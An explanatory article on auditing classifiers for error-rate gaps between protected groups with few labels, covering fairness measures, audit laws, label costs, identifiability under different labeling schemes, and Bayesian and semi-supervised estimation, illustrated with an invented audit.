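# Auditing a classifier across protected groups when labels are scarce

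## What a subgroup audit measures and why labels run short

A subgroup audit checks whether a classifier makes more mistakes, or different ones, for some groups of people than for others. The classifier may read chest images for signs of disease, screen loan applications or sort job candidates. It gives each case a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns the score into a yes-or-no decision, called the flag. The auditor compares the flags with the truth separately for each group, such as women and men or older and younger patients.

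Whoever runs the classifier has a score and a flag for every case, because the software produces both. They often lack the label, which is the true outcome of the case, because an expert, a test or a later event has to establish it. A typical audit therefore starts with a small labeled sample and a large unlabeled pool, for which the auditor has only the inputs, the group and the classifier's output.

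An auditor also has to decide which outcome to treat as the truth. Gao and Gronsbell (2026), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, describe a commercial system that guided treatment decisions for millions of patients in the United States. It predicted healthcare cost as a proxy for healthcare need. Because of unequal access to care and treatment, Black patients incurred lower costs than white patients with a comparable burden of disease, so the system selected too few Black patients for its care programs. Cost data are plentiful and inexpensive to collect, but an auditor who had used them as labels could easily have missed the problem.

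### The measures, from one table of counts

Suppose a classifier has processed 10,000 cases, 8,000 from group A and 2,000 from group B, and suppose for the moment that the auditor has every label. The audit is invented, and its counts are these:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, truly positive | 1,440 | 320 |
| Flagged, truly negative | 320 | 80 |
| Not flagged, truly positive | 160 | 80 |
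| Not flagged, truly negative | 6,080 | 1,520 |
| All cases | 8,000 | 2,000 |

Prevalence, the share of a group whose true label is positive, is 20% in both groups (1,600 of 8,000 and 400 of 2,000). All the usual performance measures are ratios of counts in this table.

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of actual positives that the classifier flags. It is 90% in group A (1,440 of 1,600) and 80% in group B (320 of 400). The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of actual negatives that the classifier flags, which is 5% in both groups. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that are actually positive. It is 82% in group A (1,440 of 1,760) and 80% in group B (320 of 400). Accuracy is the share of all cases that the classifier gets right, which is 94% in group A and 92% in group B.

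A gap is the difference between two groups in one of these measures. In the example, the TPR gap is 10 points and the accuracy gap is 2. The accuracy gap is smaller because four in five cases are actually negative, and the classifier does equally well on those in both groups. If the classifier looks for a disease, the TPR gap is the one that matters to patients, because it means a sick person in group B is twice as likely to be missed as a sick person in group A.

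Equal TPRs across groups are called "equal opportunity", equal FPRs "predictive equality", and equal PPVs "predictive parity". Which of these an auditor should care about depends on whether mistakes harm people the classifier fails to flag, such as a patient with a missed tumor, or people it wrongly flags, such as a customer who gets a false fraud alert.

### What an auditor can read off without labels

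Gao and Gronsbell write the measures in a form that makes clear where labels come in. For each group, let f be the share of cases with a flag, p the prevalence, and h the share of cases that are both flagged and positive. Then:

- TPR = h / p
- FPR = (f − h) / (1 − p)
- PPV = h / f
- accuracy = 1 − p − f + 2h

In group A, the share of cases flagged (f) is 0.22, the share that are truly positive (p) is 0.20, and the share that are both (h) is 0.18. In group B, the three values are 0.20, 0.20 and 0.16. An auditor can get f almost exactly by counting flags in the unlabeled pool, but p and h depend on true outcomes, so estimating them requires labels. PPV, which is h/f, is slightly easier to estimate than the other metrics because only h is missing.

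The share f is also a measure, called the selection rate. Demographic parity requires selection rates to be equal across groups. An auditor can check this now on the whole pool, without any labels. The rates here are 22% and 20%, a gap of 2 points.

The drawback is that selection rates don't show whether the right cases were flagged. If the classifier wrongly flagged 40 more cases in group B, the group's FPR would rise from 5% to 7.5%, and its selection rate would be 22% (440 of 2,000 cases), the same as group A's. Demographic parity would then hold exactly, but the TPR gap would still be 10 points, and group B would be worse off than before.

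### Which measures the law asks for

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a bias audit that needs no labels. The law covers automated tools for hiring and promotion and, as Cunningham and Witt explain in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), requires employers to obtain an independent audit every year and publish a summary. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the auditor computes the selection rate for each sex, each race or ethnicity and each combination of the two, then divides it by the rate of the most selected category to get the impact ratio. (For tools that only give scores, the auditor uses the share of each category scoring above the median instead of the selection rate.) In the rule's own example, 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women move forward, 48% and 47%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.979.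 The calculation does not consider whether any of these people would have been good at the job. In the invented audit, the impact ratio would be 0.20 / 0.22, or 0.91, which would not reveal the 10-point TPR gap.

The impact ratio needs no labels, but it is still subject to chance. The smallest category in the same example has 17 applicants, of whom 7 go forward, for an impact ratio of 0.789. If only 6 had gone forward, the ratio would have been 0.676.

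The law is in force, but the city has enforced it weakly. The New York State Comptroller audited the enforcement in December 2025 and found it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Cunningham and Witt report that the Comptroller's staff flagged substantially more possible violations than the city department had in the same sample of companies. Enforcement may be getting stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect the department to be more aggressive and lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's early priorities.

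Under the European Union's AI Act, the technical documentation of a high-risk system must cover "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups of persons" on whom its makers intend it to be used (European Commission, *Annex 4*). This requirement is harder to meet, because nobody can state a group's accuracy without labels from that group. These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). For the uses listed as high-risk in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, they will apply from 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

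The American states of Illinois and Connecticut fall somewhere in between. Illinois has prohibited uses of AI in employment that have a discriminatory effect since January 2026, and Connecticut will require employers to disclose their tools from October 2027. Cunningham and Witt note that Connecticut's law does not require a bias audit, but that courts there may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. An employer who wants such evidence has to choose which measure of bias to use.

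An auditor cannot compare groups without knowing who belongs to which. The European amendments extend the legal basis in data protection law for certain processing of personal data to detect bias, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports. Under New York's rule, the auditor leaves out people whose sex or race is unknown and states how many there were, 250 in the worked example. Gao and Gronsbell assume that the group is recorded for every case, labeled or not, as it is in the invented audit. Estimating group membership, for instance from names or addresses, is a separate problem, and its errors add to the ones discussed here.

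### The price of a label

According to figures collected by Gao and Gronsbell, an annotator needs 2 to 15 minutes to label one medical image. Labeling a discharge summary, the document a hospital writes when a patient leaves, can take up to 10 minutes, and often several experienced clinicians have to agree on the answer. By contrast, crowd workers labeled the everyday photographs in ImageNet, a large public collection of images, at a rate of two per second. Medical data takes longer because labeling it requires expertise that crowd workers don't have.

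Some labels also require a wait that hiring more annotators can't shorten. *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (Ji, Smyth and Steyvers, 2020) uses several data sets, including records on defendants in Broward County, Florida, where the label is whether a person was arrested again within two years.

### How far an estimate from labels alone can miss

Suppose now that the auditor in the invented example has no labels and can get 400, for cases drawn at random. How the cases are chosen matters a great deal, and a random draw is the most favorable assumption. At 2 to 15 minutes per label, an expert would need between 13 and 100 hours. About 320 of the labels would fall in group A and 80 in group B.

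The TPR is calculated only from cases that are actually positive, and only one case in five is. That leaves the auditor with about 64 useful cases in group A and 16 in group B. The other 320 labels only show that those cases don't count toward the TPR.

The labels-only estimate, the one computed from the labeled sample and nothing else, is the share of these positives that carry a flag. Its standard error, the typical distance between such an estimate and the truth, is √(r(1 − r)/m) for a true share r and m cases:

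- Group A: √(0.90 × 0.10 / 64) = 0.0375
- Group B: √(0.80 × 0.20 / 16) = 0.100
- The gap: √(0.0375² + 0.100²) = 0.107

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors, or 21 points, to either side of the estimate. Even if an auditor's estimate exactly matched the true gap of 10 points, the interval would run from −11 to +31. That range includes no gap, a modest gap in favor of group B, and a gap three times as large as the true one.

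Group B has a fifth of the labels but contributes 88% of the variance (the squared standard error). With only 16 positives, classifying one of them differently changes the group's TPR by more than 6 percentage points. The number of positives also varies by chance, and a draw of 80 cases could easily contain 10 or 22. At sizes like these, the formula for the interval is only a rough approximation.

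Other measures fare differently with the same 400 labels:

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Gap, in points | 95% interval, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 90% | 80% | 10 | ± 21 |
| PPV | 82% | 80% | 2 | ± 22 |
| FPR | 5% | 5% | 0 | ± 6 |
| Accuracy | 94% | 92% | 2 | ± 6 |
| Selection rate | 22% | 20% | 2 | needs no labels |

Accuracy uses every label, and FPR uses the four in five that are negative. TPR uses only the positives, and PPV uses only the flagged cases. Both of these subsets are small, especially in the smaller group.

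How many labels would be enough? With n random labels there are about 0.16n positives in group A and 0.04n in group B, so the variance of the TPR gap is

0.09 / (0.16n) + 0.16 / (0.04n) = 4.56 / n.

An interval of plus or minus 5 points requires a standard error of 0.0255, which takes about 7,000 labels. That is more than seventeen times the original 400, because precision grows only with the square root of the number of labels, so halving an interval takes four times as many. Labeling 7,000 medical images would take between 230 and 1,750 hours, compared with an hour at ImageNet's rate.

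The figure of 7,000 labels is for an audit that treats the 10,000 cases as a sample of the classifier's ongoing work, as audits normally do. An auditor who cared only about these 10,000 people would need fewer labels, though still about 4,100, because a sample of that size covers much of the pool.

Ji and colleagues ran a simulation with nearly the same setup. The smaller group made up 20% of the cases, prevalence was 20% in both groups, and the TPRs were 95% and 90%, a gap of 5 points. For each sample size, they drew 10,000 random samples and counted how often the estimated gap fell between 4 and 6 points. It took at least 96,000 labels for this to happen 95% of the time. The formula above gives about 98,000 if the smaller group has the lower TPR, so the result is not an artifact of the simulation. Of those 96,000 labels, fewer than 4,000 belong to positives in the smaller group.

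A precision of 1 point is stricter than necessary for detecting a gap of 5. Plus or minus 2.5 points would usually be enough to tell such a gap from zero, but even that takes about 15,000 labels, more than researchers commonly have. The six data sets in the same study, all real and most of them standard in fairness research, have test sets of 40 to 13,730 cases.

A noisy estimate can also have the wrong sign. Ji and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples of 50, 100 and 200 labels from four of their data sets and computed the TPR gap each time. Many estimates were two or three times the true gap or more, and a relatively large share had the opposite sign. An auditor with one of those opposite-sign samples would have named the wrong group as the one with the lower TPR. In the invented audit, with 400 labels and a true gap of 10 points, the estimate has the wrong sign in about one in six draws.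 To report the gap with some confidence, the auditor would need an interval wholly above zero, and roughly 15% of draws produce one.

Average errors on the real data are of the same order. With 200 labels, the labels-only estimate of a small neural network's TPR gap was off by an average of 16 points between women and men in census income data, 17 points between older and younger customers in data from a Portuguese bank, and 10 points between women and men in the Florida rearrest data. The average errors on German credit records, 5 points by age and under 1 point by gender, make the method look more accurate than it is. The German test set has only 334 cases, the gap in those cases was treated as the true gap, and 200 labels cover more than half of them.

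The error also depends on the measure. In the bank data, where only 11% of cases are positive, estimates from 100 labels were off by an average of 4 points for the accuracy gap and 26 points for the TPR gap. For the comparisons by race in the income and rearrest data, the study gives no labels-only average for the TPR gap even at 200 labels, because a random sample of that size can contain no positive cases from one of the groups, which leaves that group's TPR undefined.

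## When unlabeled cases can say anything about errors

Besides the 400 labeled cases, the auditor in the invented example has 9,600 unlabeled cases, each with inputs, a score and a flag. The auditor can use these to estimate almost exactly how scores and recorded features, such as age, are distributed in each group. But the auditor needs labels, or an assumption in their place, to estimate how often cases with a given score turn out to be positive.

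### Two worlds with the same unlabeled data

Take the 2,000 cases in group B, of which the classifier flagged 400. Suppose 320 of the flagged cases are positive. Among the 1,600 cases without a flag, there could be 80 positives, as in the invented audit, or there could be 240:

| Group B | 80 missed positives | 240 missed positives |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged cases | 400 | 400 |
| Flagged and positive | 320 | 320 |
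| TPR | 80% | 57% |
| FPR | 5% | 5.6% |
| PPV | 80% | 80% |
| TPR gap with group A | 10 points | 33 points |

All 2,000 cases have the same inputs in both worlds, and therefore the same scores and flags, because the classifier doesn't use the outcomes. An auditor with only these data can't tell the worlds apart, and having 2 million such cases wouldn't help. Any method that uses only unlabeled data has to return the same TPR for both. If it returns 80%, it is 23 points off in the world with 240 missed positives. The midpoint, 69%, has the smallest worst-case error, because it is 11 points off in either world.

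Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if it has the same value in any two scenarios that produce the same data. The pool alone is enough to identify the selection rate but not the TPR.

The scores can be used to estimate the number of missed positives if they are calibrated in group B, meaning that about 5% of the cases scored 0.05 are positive, for example. Suppose the 1,600 unflagged cases have an average score of 0.05. Calibrated scores would then predict 0.05 × 1,600 = 80 missed positives. If there are actually 240, the scores are too low by a factor of three. An auditor can't detect this from the unlabeled cases alone, because checking calibration requires known outcomes.

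A few labels can distinguish the two scenarios. If 80 random cases in group B are labeled, about 64 of them will be unflagged. On average, those 64 include 3 positives in one scenario and 10 in the other.

### How the labeled sample can relate to the pool

Labels help only if the auditor knows how the labeled cases relate to the unlabeled ones. In the table below, x is everything recorded about a case, including its group, score and flag, and y is its label.

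| Relation | Formula | Example | What sample and pool identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labeling | P(labeled ∣ x, y) = P(labeled) | The auditor draws cases by lot and sends them to a radiologist | Every measure |
| Labeling by recorded features | P(labeled ∣ x, y) = P(labeled ∣ x) | The radiologist gets more of the borderline scores | Every measure, if each kind of case has some chance of a label |
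| Covariate shift | Same P(y ∣ x) in sample and pool, different P(x) | The labels come from a hospital with younger patients | Every measure, if the sample contains every kind of case in the pool |
| Label shift | Same P(x ∣ y) in sample and pool, different P(y) | Researchers built a test set with equal numbers of sick and healthy people | Every measure, if TPR and FPR differ |
| Outcomes for approved cases only | P(labeled ∣ not approved) = 0 | A bank learns who repays only from the loans it grants | PPV, but not TPR or FPR |
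| Unrestricted difference | None | A vendor can't say where its labels came from | Selection rates only |

Gao and Gronsbell assume random labeling, which statisticians call "missing completely at random". Anyone with a list of the cases and a random number generator can easily arrange it. Labeling the groups at different rates does no harm, since the auditor estimates each group's measures separately.

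Choosing which cases to label by their recorded features biases an estimate made from the labels alone, but the auditor can use the pool to correct it. Suppose the auditor labels 40 flagged and 40 unflagged cases from group B. About 32 of the flagged cases and 2 of the unflagged ones will be positive, which gives a TPR of 32/34, or 94%. The pool contains 400 flagged and 1,600 unflagged cases from group B, so the labels represent 0.80 × 400 = 320 flagged positives and 0.05 × 1,600 = 80 missed ones. The corrected TPR is 320/400, or 80% again. When privacy rules prevent access to individual records, summaries may be enough. *Semi-supervised inference using unlabeled summary statistics* (Yu, 2024) shows that the pool's means and covariances can help correct selection bias in estimates of an average.

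Under covariate shift and label shift, the labeled cases usually come from another place or time, and no one knows each case's chance of getting a label. The auditor has to assume that some part of the relation between x and y stayed the same, and the choice of part makes a large difference. Suppose the labels for group B are from last year and match the invented audit, but this year the classifier flags 600 of the 2,000 cases instead of 400. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the flag is the only recorded feature.

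- Under covariate shift, 80% of flagged and 5% of unflagged cases are still positive. That makes 480 flagged and 70 missed positives, so the TPR has risen to 87%.
- Under label shift, the classifier still flags 80% of positives and 5% of negatives. Only a prevalence of one third produces 600 flags at those rates, and the TPR is still 80%.

If group A has not changed, the same data give a TPR gap of 3 points under one assumption and 10 under the other. Subject knowledge can help to choose between them. Label shift is plausible when the outcome produces the inputs, as a disease produces symptoms, but less so when the inputs come first, as income and debts do in lending.

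The bank's problem is different because some cases have no chance of getting a label. Suppose a flag means approval and a positive is an applicant who would repay. The bank can compute its PPV, the share of approved applicants who repay, but it never learns how many rejected applicants would have repaid. Hospitals face the same problem when only flagged patients get a biopsy. In both worlds above, labeling all 400 flagged cases in group B would yield 320 positives. With only those labels, the TPR could be anything from 17%, if all 1,600 unflagged cases are positive, to 100%, if none are.

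If the labeled and unlabeled cases can differ in any way, the unlabeled cases can't be used to correct the error estimates. De Paolis Kaluza, Tholeti and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Fairness Metrics Accurate?*, point out that estimation errors from biased selection don't shrink as the labeled sample grows. More labels from the same unknown source only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

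### What an auditor can test without new labels

An auditor can partly test whether cases were chosen for labeling at random by comparing labeled and unlabeled cases on everything recorded for both. In group B, 20% of cases are flagged, so 80 cases chosen at random should include about 16 flagged ones, give or take 4. If 30 of the 80 are flagged, the choice was almost certainly not random.

Passing this test proves much less than failing it. Suppose that unflagged patients get a label only if they come back to the hospital, and that the sick are twice as likely to come back as the healthy. The missed positives then count double in the labeled sample, and the labels-only estimate of the TPR falls from 80% to 67%. But the share of flagged cases in the sample falls only from 20% to 19%, a change too small to detect with 80 labels. The same weakness affects labeling by recorded features, where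 the auditor has to trust that nothing unrecorded influenced which cases were labeled.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the inputs stays the same. Unlabeled cases can show that the patients in the pool are older, but without labels from the pool no one can check whether patients of the same age are still equally likely to be ill.

Label shift is easier to refute. If it holds, the pool's scores must be a mix of the scores of labeled positives and labeled negatives. An auditor can look for a mixing proportion that reproduces the pool's score histogram. If none does, the assumption is wrong. But other kinds of shift can also produce a good fit. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the type of shift as generally difficult or impossible to identify from unlabeled data.

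An auditor can easily tell from the records when only approved cases have labels, but knowing this doesn't supply the missing outcomes.

### When the pool makes an estimate more precise

Under random labeling, the labels-only estimate is already right on average, and all the pool can add is precision. How much it adds depends on the size of the pool and on how well the recorded information predicts outcomes within the group. A formula from Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, contains both conditions. With n labeled and N unlabeled cases, the largest share of the variance that the pool can remove is

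R² / (1 + n/N).

R² measures how predictable each case's contribution to the estimate is. For a group with TPR r and prevalence p, a flagged positive contributes (1 − r)/p, a missed positive contributes −r/p, and a negative contributes nothing. In group B these contributions are +1, −4 and 0. Since 16% of the cases are flagged positives and 4% are missed positives, the variance of the contributions is 0.16 × 1 + 0.04 × 16 = 0.80.

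Now suppose the auditor knows only the flag. A flagged case is positive 80% of the time, so its expected contribution is 0.8. An unflagged case is positive 5% of the time, so its expected contribution is −0.2. The variance of these expected values is 0.20 × 0.64 + 0.80 × 0.04 = 0.16, and R² is 0.16/0.80, or 20%.

A score can do better if it separates likely misses from the rest. Suppose all 80 missed positives are among 200 cases scored just below the threshold. Those cases have an expected contribution of −1.6, the other 1,400 unflagged cases have 0, and R² rises to 48%. For various pool sizes, the formula gives these reductions in variance:

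| Unlabeled cases per labeled case | Flag only | Score that singles out near misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 24% |
| 5 | 17% | 40% |
| 24 (the invented audit) | 19% | 46% |
| Unlimited | 20% | 48% |

A pool five times the size of the sample already brings most of the benefit. In the invented audit, the better score would make the 80 labels in group B as informative as about 148 labels, and the flag alone would make them as informative as about 99. These figures assume a large sample and the best possible use of the pool. In practice, the auditor must also use the same few labels to learn how scores relate to outcomes.

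The last row is the limit on how much unlabeled cases can help. Xu, Witten and Shojaie (2025) prove in *A Unified Framework for Semiparametrically Efficient Semi-Supervised Learning* that even if the auditor knows the distribution of inputs perfectly, part of the variance remains, and only labels can reduce it. They also show that the unlabeled pool is useless when the measure depends only on how y relates to x, not on how common each x is. PPV is an example if the flag is the only input on record, because counting flagged cases more precisely doesn't help establish what share of them are positive. If scores are also recorded, the pool can help, because PPV depends on how many of the flagged cases barely crossed the threshold.

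The prediction has to be informative within the group. A feature that only distinguishes group B from group A has the same value for everyone in group B, so it can't reduce the variance there. Gao and Gronsbell reduced the variance by about 50% in two real audits, one of health records and one of medical images, by using other patient information along with the score.

A language model's guesses at the missing labels are one more predictor, with the same kind of limit on how much they can help. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when the model acting as judge is no more accurate than the model under evaluation, no method of correcting the judge's errors can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. The reductions they measured in practice were smaller.

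### Labels that no pool can replace

*Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) contains strong negative results, but most of them concern a situation that an auditor can avoid. In that situation, the developer may have had the evaluator's labeled cases during training and done anything with them, including making the model memorize the answers. Talwar proves that the evaluator can then estimate error rates reliably only if a limited number of distinct inputs account for nearly all cases. Otherwise, two models could agree on every labeled case while one is good and the other bad on everything else.

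Chest images hardly ever repeat, but some uses are repetitive enough that familiar inputs could be used for evaluation. In a collection of Reddit posts that Talwar cites, 1,000 words account for nearly three quarters of 4.2 billion word occurrences, so even familiar words could be used to evaluate a text-to-speech system.

Another of Talwar's theorems assumes the evaluator can run the model on unlimited new unlabeled cases. Even then, the evaluator can't determine the model's errors if the labels fit several rules linking inputs to outcomes. The model may follow one of those rules while the true outcomes follow another, and every check on unlabeled cases gives the same result whether or not the two rules match. Talwar finds exceptions, but they require knowing that the true rule belongs to a narrow mathematical family, which no one knows about a disease or a loan default.

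These negative results apply to an auditor who reuses a vendor's old test set, but not to one who labels new random cases after the developer has finished the classifier. Talwar restates the standard theorem for new labels, in which the number needed depends on the desired precision, as in the earlier calculation for the invented audit, and not on the classifier's complexity. The theorem covers p and h, the two shares that make up the TPR. Talwar assumes that the population stays the same, so the paper offers no guidance on labels from a different population.

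*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg et al., 2022) shows that, with labels from one population and only inputs from another, a classifier's accuracy in the second population is identifiable only if P(y ∣ x) there is also identifiable. Garg and colleagues nonetheless propose a practical method that uses the labeled data to set a threshold on the classifier's confidence, then predicts accuracy as the share of unlabeled cases above that threshold. In group B, the method would give the same estimate whether the classifier had missed 80 positives or 240.

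*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) extends the impossibility to the scores of true positives, on which the TPR depends. Han, Qu and colleagues prove this by comparing two populations with identical inputs. In one, some cases that look unlikely to be positive are positive, as in the example of group B. They also calculate how many labels from the new population would help. Suppose an auditor wants one score cutoff that captures at least 90% of positives and another that captures at least 90% of negatives, with 95% confidence that both do. By their formula, this takes at least 42 labeled positives and 42 labeled negatives. At a prevalence of 20%, finding 42 positives in group B takes labeling about 210 randomly chosen cases.

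Since 2022, researchers have mostly looked for weaker assumptions. De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues assume that each class consists of subpopulations whose shares may change, which allows both P(y ∣ x) and P(x ∣ y) to differ between sample and pool. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) considers distributions that match chosen statistics of the pool and selects the one closest to the labeled data. It reports error estimates 30% to 70% better than earlier methods on several shifts, but the real population need not be the closest distribution. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), performance estimation without labels still commonly assumes that P(y ∣ x) has not changed.

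A method described as "label-free" can still depend on labels collected elsewhere. *Learning to Evaluate* (Pham, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) trains a system on many reference models whose accuracy on labeled data is known, then uses it to predict a new model's accuracy on unlabeled data. For images, the paper generates training examples by changing features such as lighting or background while keeping the label the same. These examples therefore don't include populations in which similar images have different outcomes. The system also predicts overall accuracy, which can hide a TPR gap between groups.

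### Questions for whoever supplied the labels

An auditor can't tell from the data how the labeled cases relate to the pool, so they have to ask the supplier. The supplier's answers to the following questions are usually enough to place the sample in the table of relations above.

- How did you choose the cases to label? Ask for the written rule or the code. "A representative sample" is not an answer.
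- Did some cases have a higher chance of selection than others, and did you record each case's chance? If so, the auditor can correct for it.
- Which cases could never have received a label? Rejected applicants and patients without a follow-up test are the usual ones.
- How many of the selected cases ended up without a label, and why? A random draw stops being random if the sick return for their appointments and the healthy don't.
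- Where and when did the labeled cases arise, and has the classifier, its threshold or the population changed since?
- Did the people who assigned the labels see the score or the flag? If they tended to agree with it, the classifier will look better than it is.
- Did the developer have access to these labels while training the classifier or choosing its threshold?
- Can the auditor draw a few dozen unflagged cases from each group at random and have them labeled? Missed positives are among these cases, and suppliers often have the fewest labels for them.

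## Adding prior information to a small labeled sample

Before seeing any labels, an auditor may know how well a classifier did for other groups, in an earlier test or at another hospital, or how common the outcome is. Bayesian statistics combines such knowledge with the labels. The auditor expresses the knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the values a measure could take, and updates it with the labeled cases to get a posterior. The prior acts like extra labels, which helps if the knowledge applies to the group under audit but misleads the auditor if it doesn't.

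### The beta-binomial model

Suppose 16 of group B's 80 labeled cases are positive and the classifier flagged 13 of them. The labels-only estimate of the TPR is 13/16, or 81%. The beta-binomial model uses a Beta(a, b) prior, which is equivalent to having already seen a flagged positives and b missed ones. Adding the 13 flagged and 3 missed positives from the sample gives a posterior of Beta(a + 13, b + 3), with mean (a + 13)/(a + b + 16).

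Beta(1, 1) is the flat prior, under which every TPR from 0 to 100% is equally likely. It gives:

- Posterior: Beta(14, 4)
- Mean: 14/18 = 0.78
- Standard deviation: √(14 × 4 / (18² × 19)) = 0.095

The 95% interval runs from 57% to 93%. The mean is a little below 81% because the two imaginary cases, one flagged and one missed, pull it toward 50%.

Ji and colleagues use flat priors of this kind. The posterior for the gap between two groups has no simple formula, so they draw a TPR for each group from its posterior, subtract one from the other and repeat. If the classifier flagged 58 of group A's 64 labeled positives, the average gap across draws is 12 points. About seven in eight draws are above zero, and the 95% interval is roughly −6 to +34. A flat prior adds almost no information, so the interval is nearly as wide as before.

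Its main use is with counts so small that the usual formula breaks down. Had the classifier flagged all 16 positives, the formula would give a standard error of zero. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, show this failure in census income data. They compare each group's selection rate with everyone else's, and their 95% intervals for the difference, in points, are:

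| People in the group | Usual formula | Flat prior | Prior from training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −20 to −19 | −19 to +49 | −24 to +4 |
| 12 | −27 to +4 | −18 to +18 | −20 to +5 |
| 210 | −18 to −12 | −17 to −12 | −18 to −12 |
| 1,522 | −13 to −10 | −13 to −10 | −14 to −11 |

The classifier selected neither of the two people in the smallest group, and the usual formula gives that 0% rate no margin of error. A flat prior also skews the result in a group this small, pulling the rate toward 50% so that most of the interval lies above zero. In a group of 210 people, the prior has little effect. Ferrara and colleagues recommend the Bayesian interval when any of the counts behind a comparison is below 30. Group B in the invented audit meets that condition, with only 3 missed positives among its labels.

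### A prior borrowed from the other group

Suppose the auditor expects the classifier to flag about 90% of positives in group B because it flags 90% in group A. The auditor can encode this expectation as a Beta(90, 10) prior, or as a Beta(9, 1) prior, which has the same mean but a tenth of the strength.

| Prior for group B | Posterior | Mean TPR | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
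| Beta(1, 1) | Beta(14, 4) | 0.78 | 0.095 | 57% to 93% |
| Beta(9, 1) | Beta(22, 4) | 0.85 | 0.069 | 69% to 95% |
| Beta(90, 10) | Beta(103, 13) | 0.89 | 0.029 | 82% to 94% |

With the strongest prior, the estimated gap falls from 12 points to less than 1, and the interval for group B excludes its true TPR of 80%. The auditor would confidently and wrongly report near-equal performance. The prior counts as 100 positives against 16 real ones, so it has 86% of the weight in the estimate. Even if the auditor labeled all 2,000 cases in group B and found that the classifier had flagged 320 of the 400 positives, the posterior mean would still be 410/500, or 82%.

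The labels provide little evidence of the mistake. Even if group B's TPR were 90%, the classifier would flag 13 or fewer of 16 sampled positives about one time in five.

This prior builds in the assumption that the groups don't differ, which is what the audit is meant to test. Earlier labeled cases from group B are a safer source. Ferrara and colleagues built their informative priors from each group's frequencies in the training data. A TPR prior built from training data would be too high even if it used only group B's cases, because classifiers usually do better on the cases used to train them.

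### Partial pooling

Instead of choosing a prior by hand, the auditor can estimate one from all the groups together. Partial pooling treats the groups' true TPRs as draws from a common distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. For a group with labels-only estimate Z and standard error s, the pooled estimate is

μ + (Z − μ) × τ² / (τ² + s²).

A large group has a small s, so its estimate changes little, while a small group's estimate moves most of the way to the common mean.

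If the labels-only estimates in the invented audit are 90% for group A and 80% for group B, with standard errors of 3.75 and 10 points, and τ is 5 points, the best estimate of μ is 87.6%. Group A's estimate keeps 64% of its distance from that mean and group B's keeps 20%, which moves them to 89% and 86%. The estimated gap shrinks from 10 points to 3.

With only two groups, pooling just multiplies the observed gap by 2τ² / (2τ² + s²), where s is now the standard error of the gap. An observed gap of 10 points becomes:

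| Assumed spread between groups (τ) | With 400 labels | With 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | 0 |
| 5 points | 3.0 | 8.1 |
| 10 points | 6.4 | 9.5 |
| 20 points | 8.8 | 9.9 |

Multiplying the estimated gap by a positive number can't change which group is behind and adds no evidence about whether a gap exists, but it does reduce the typical error. When the true gap is 10 points, τ is 5 and the auditor has 400 labels, the pooled gap is too small by 7 points on average. But it varies so little between samples that its typical error is about 8 points, compared with 11 for the labels-only estimate. A method can therefore have a smaller typical error and still miss most of a gap.

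The auditor also has to estimate τ, by comparing the variation between the groups' estimates with the variation expected by chance. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) derives a formula for this. Applied to the same estimates of 90% and 80%, it gives a τ of 3 points and a pooled gap of 2 points, though two groups are too few to estimate τ well. If the groups had differed by no more than chance would explain, the formula would have set τ to zero and given both groups the same TPR.

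Partial pooling makes more sense with many groups. Medical statisticians use it to estimate how well a treatment works in perhaps 10 to 30 kinds of patients. According to *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026), regulatory guidance also proposes it, and evidence from identical late-stage trials suggests that it can predict effects better than standard estimates do. Auditors can also pool things other than TPRs, such as the curves that calibrate each group's scores, as Ji and colleagues do.

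### Modeling the scores

A TPR computed from flags does not reflect how far each score was from the threshold, so a positive case scored just above it counts the same as one scored 0.99. In *Model-based metrics*, Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021) use the scores themselves to fit a second model, the evaluation model, which describes how the classifier's scores are distributed given a person's true outcome, group and other recorded traits. They fit it to all labeled cases, so data on younger Black men and older white men can inform the estimates for older Black men. Then they simulate many scores for each group from the fitted model and compute the performance measures from those.

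Miller and colleagues simulated heart disease screening with six classifiers and five million people, so they knew the true answers. They then drew samples of 10,000. For each classifier, at least one version of their method beat the standard group-by-group estimates. In a second test, they drew samples of 5,000 from 96,229 hospital admissions of diabetes patients. As in the simulation, the gains were largest in the smallest groups.

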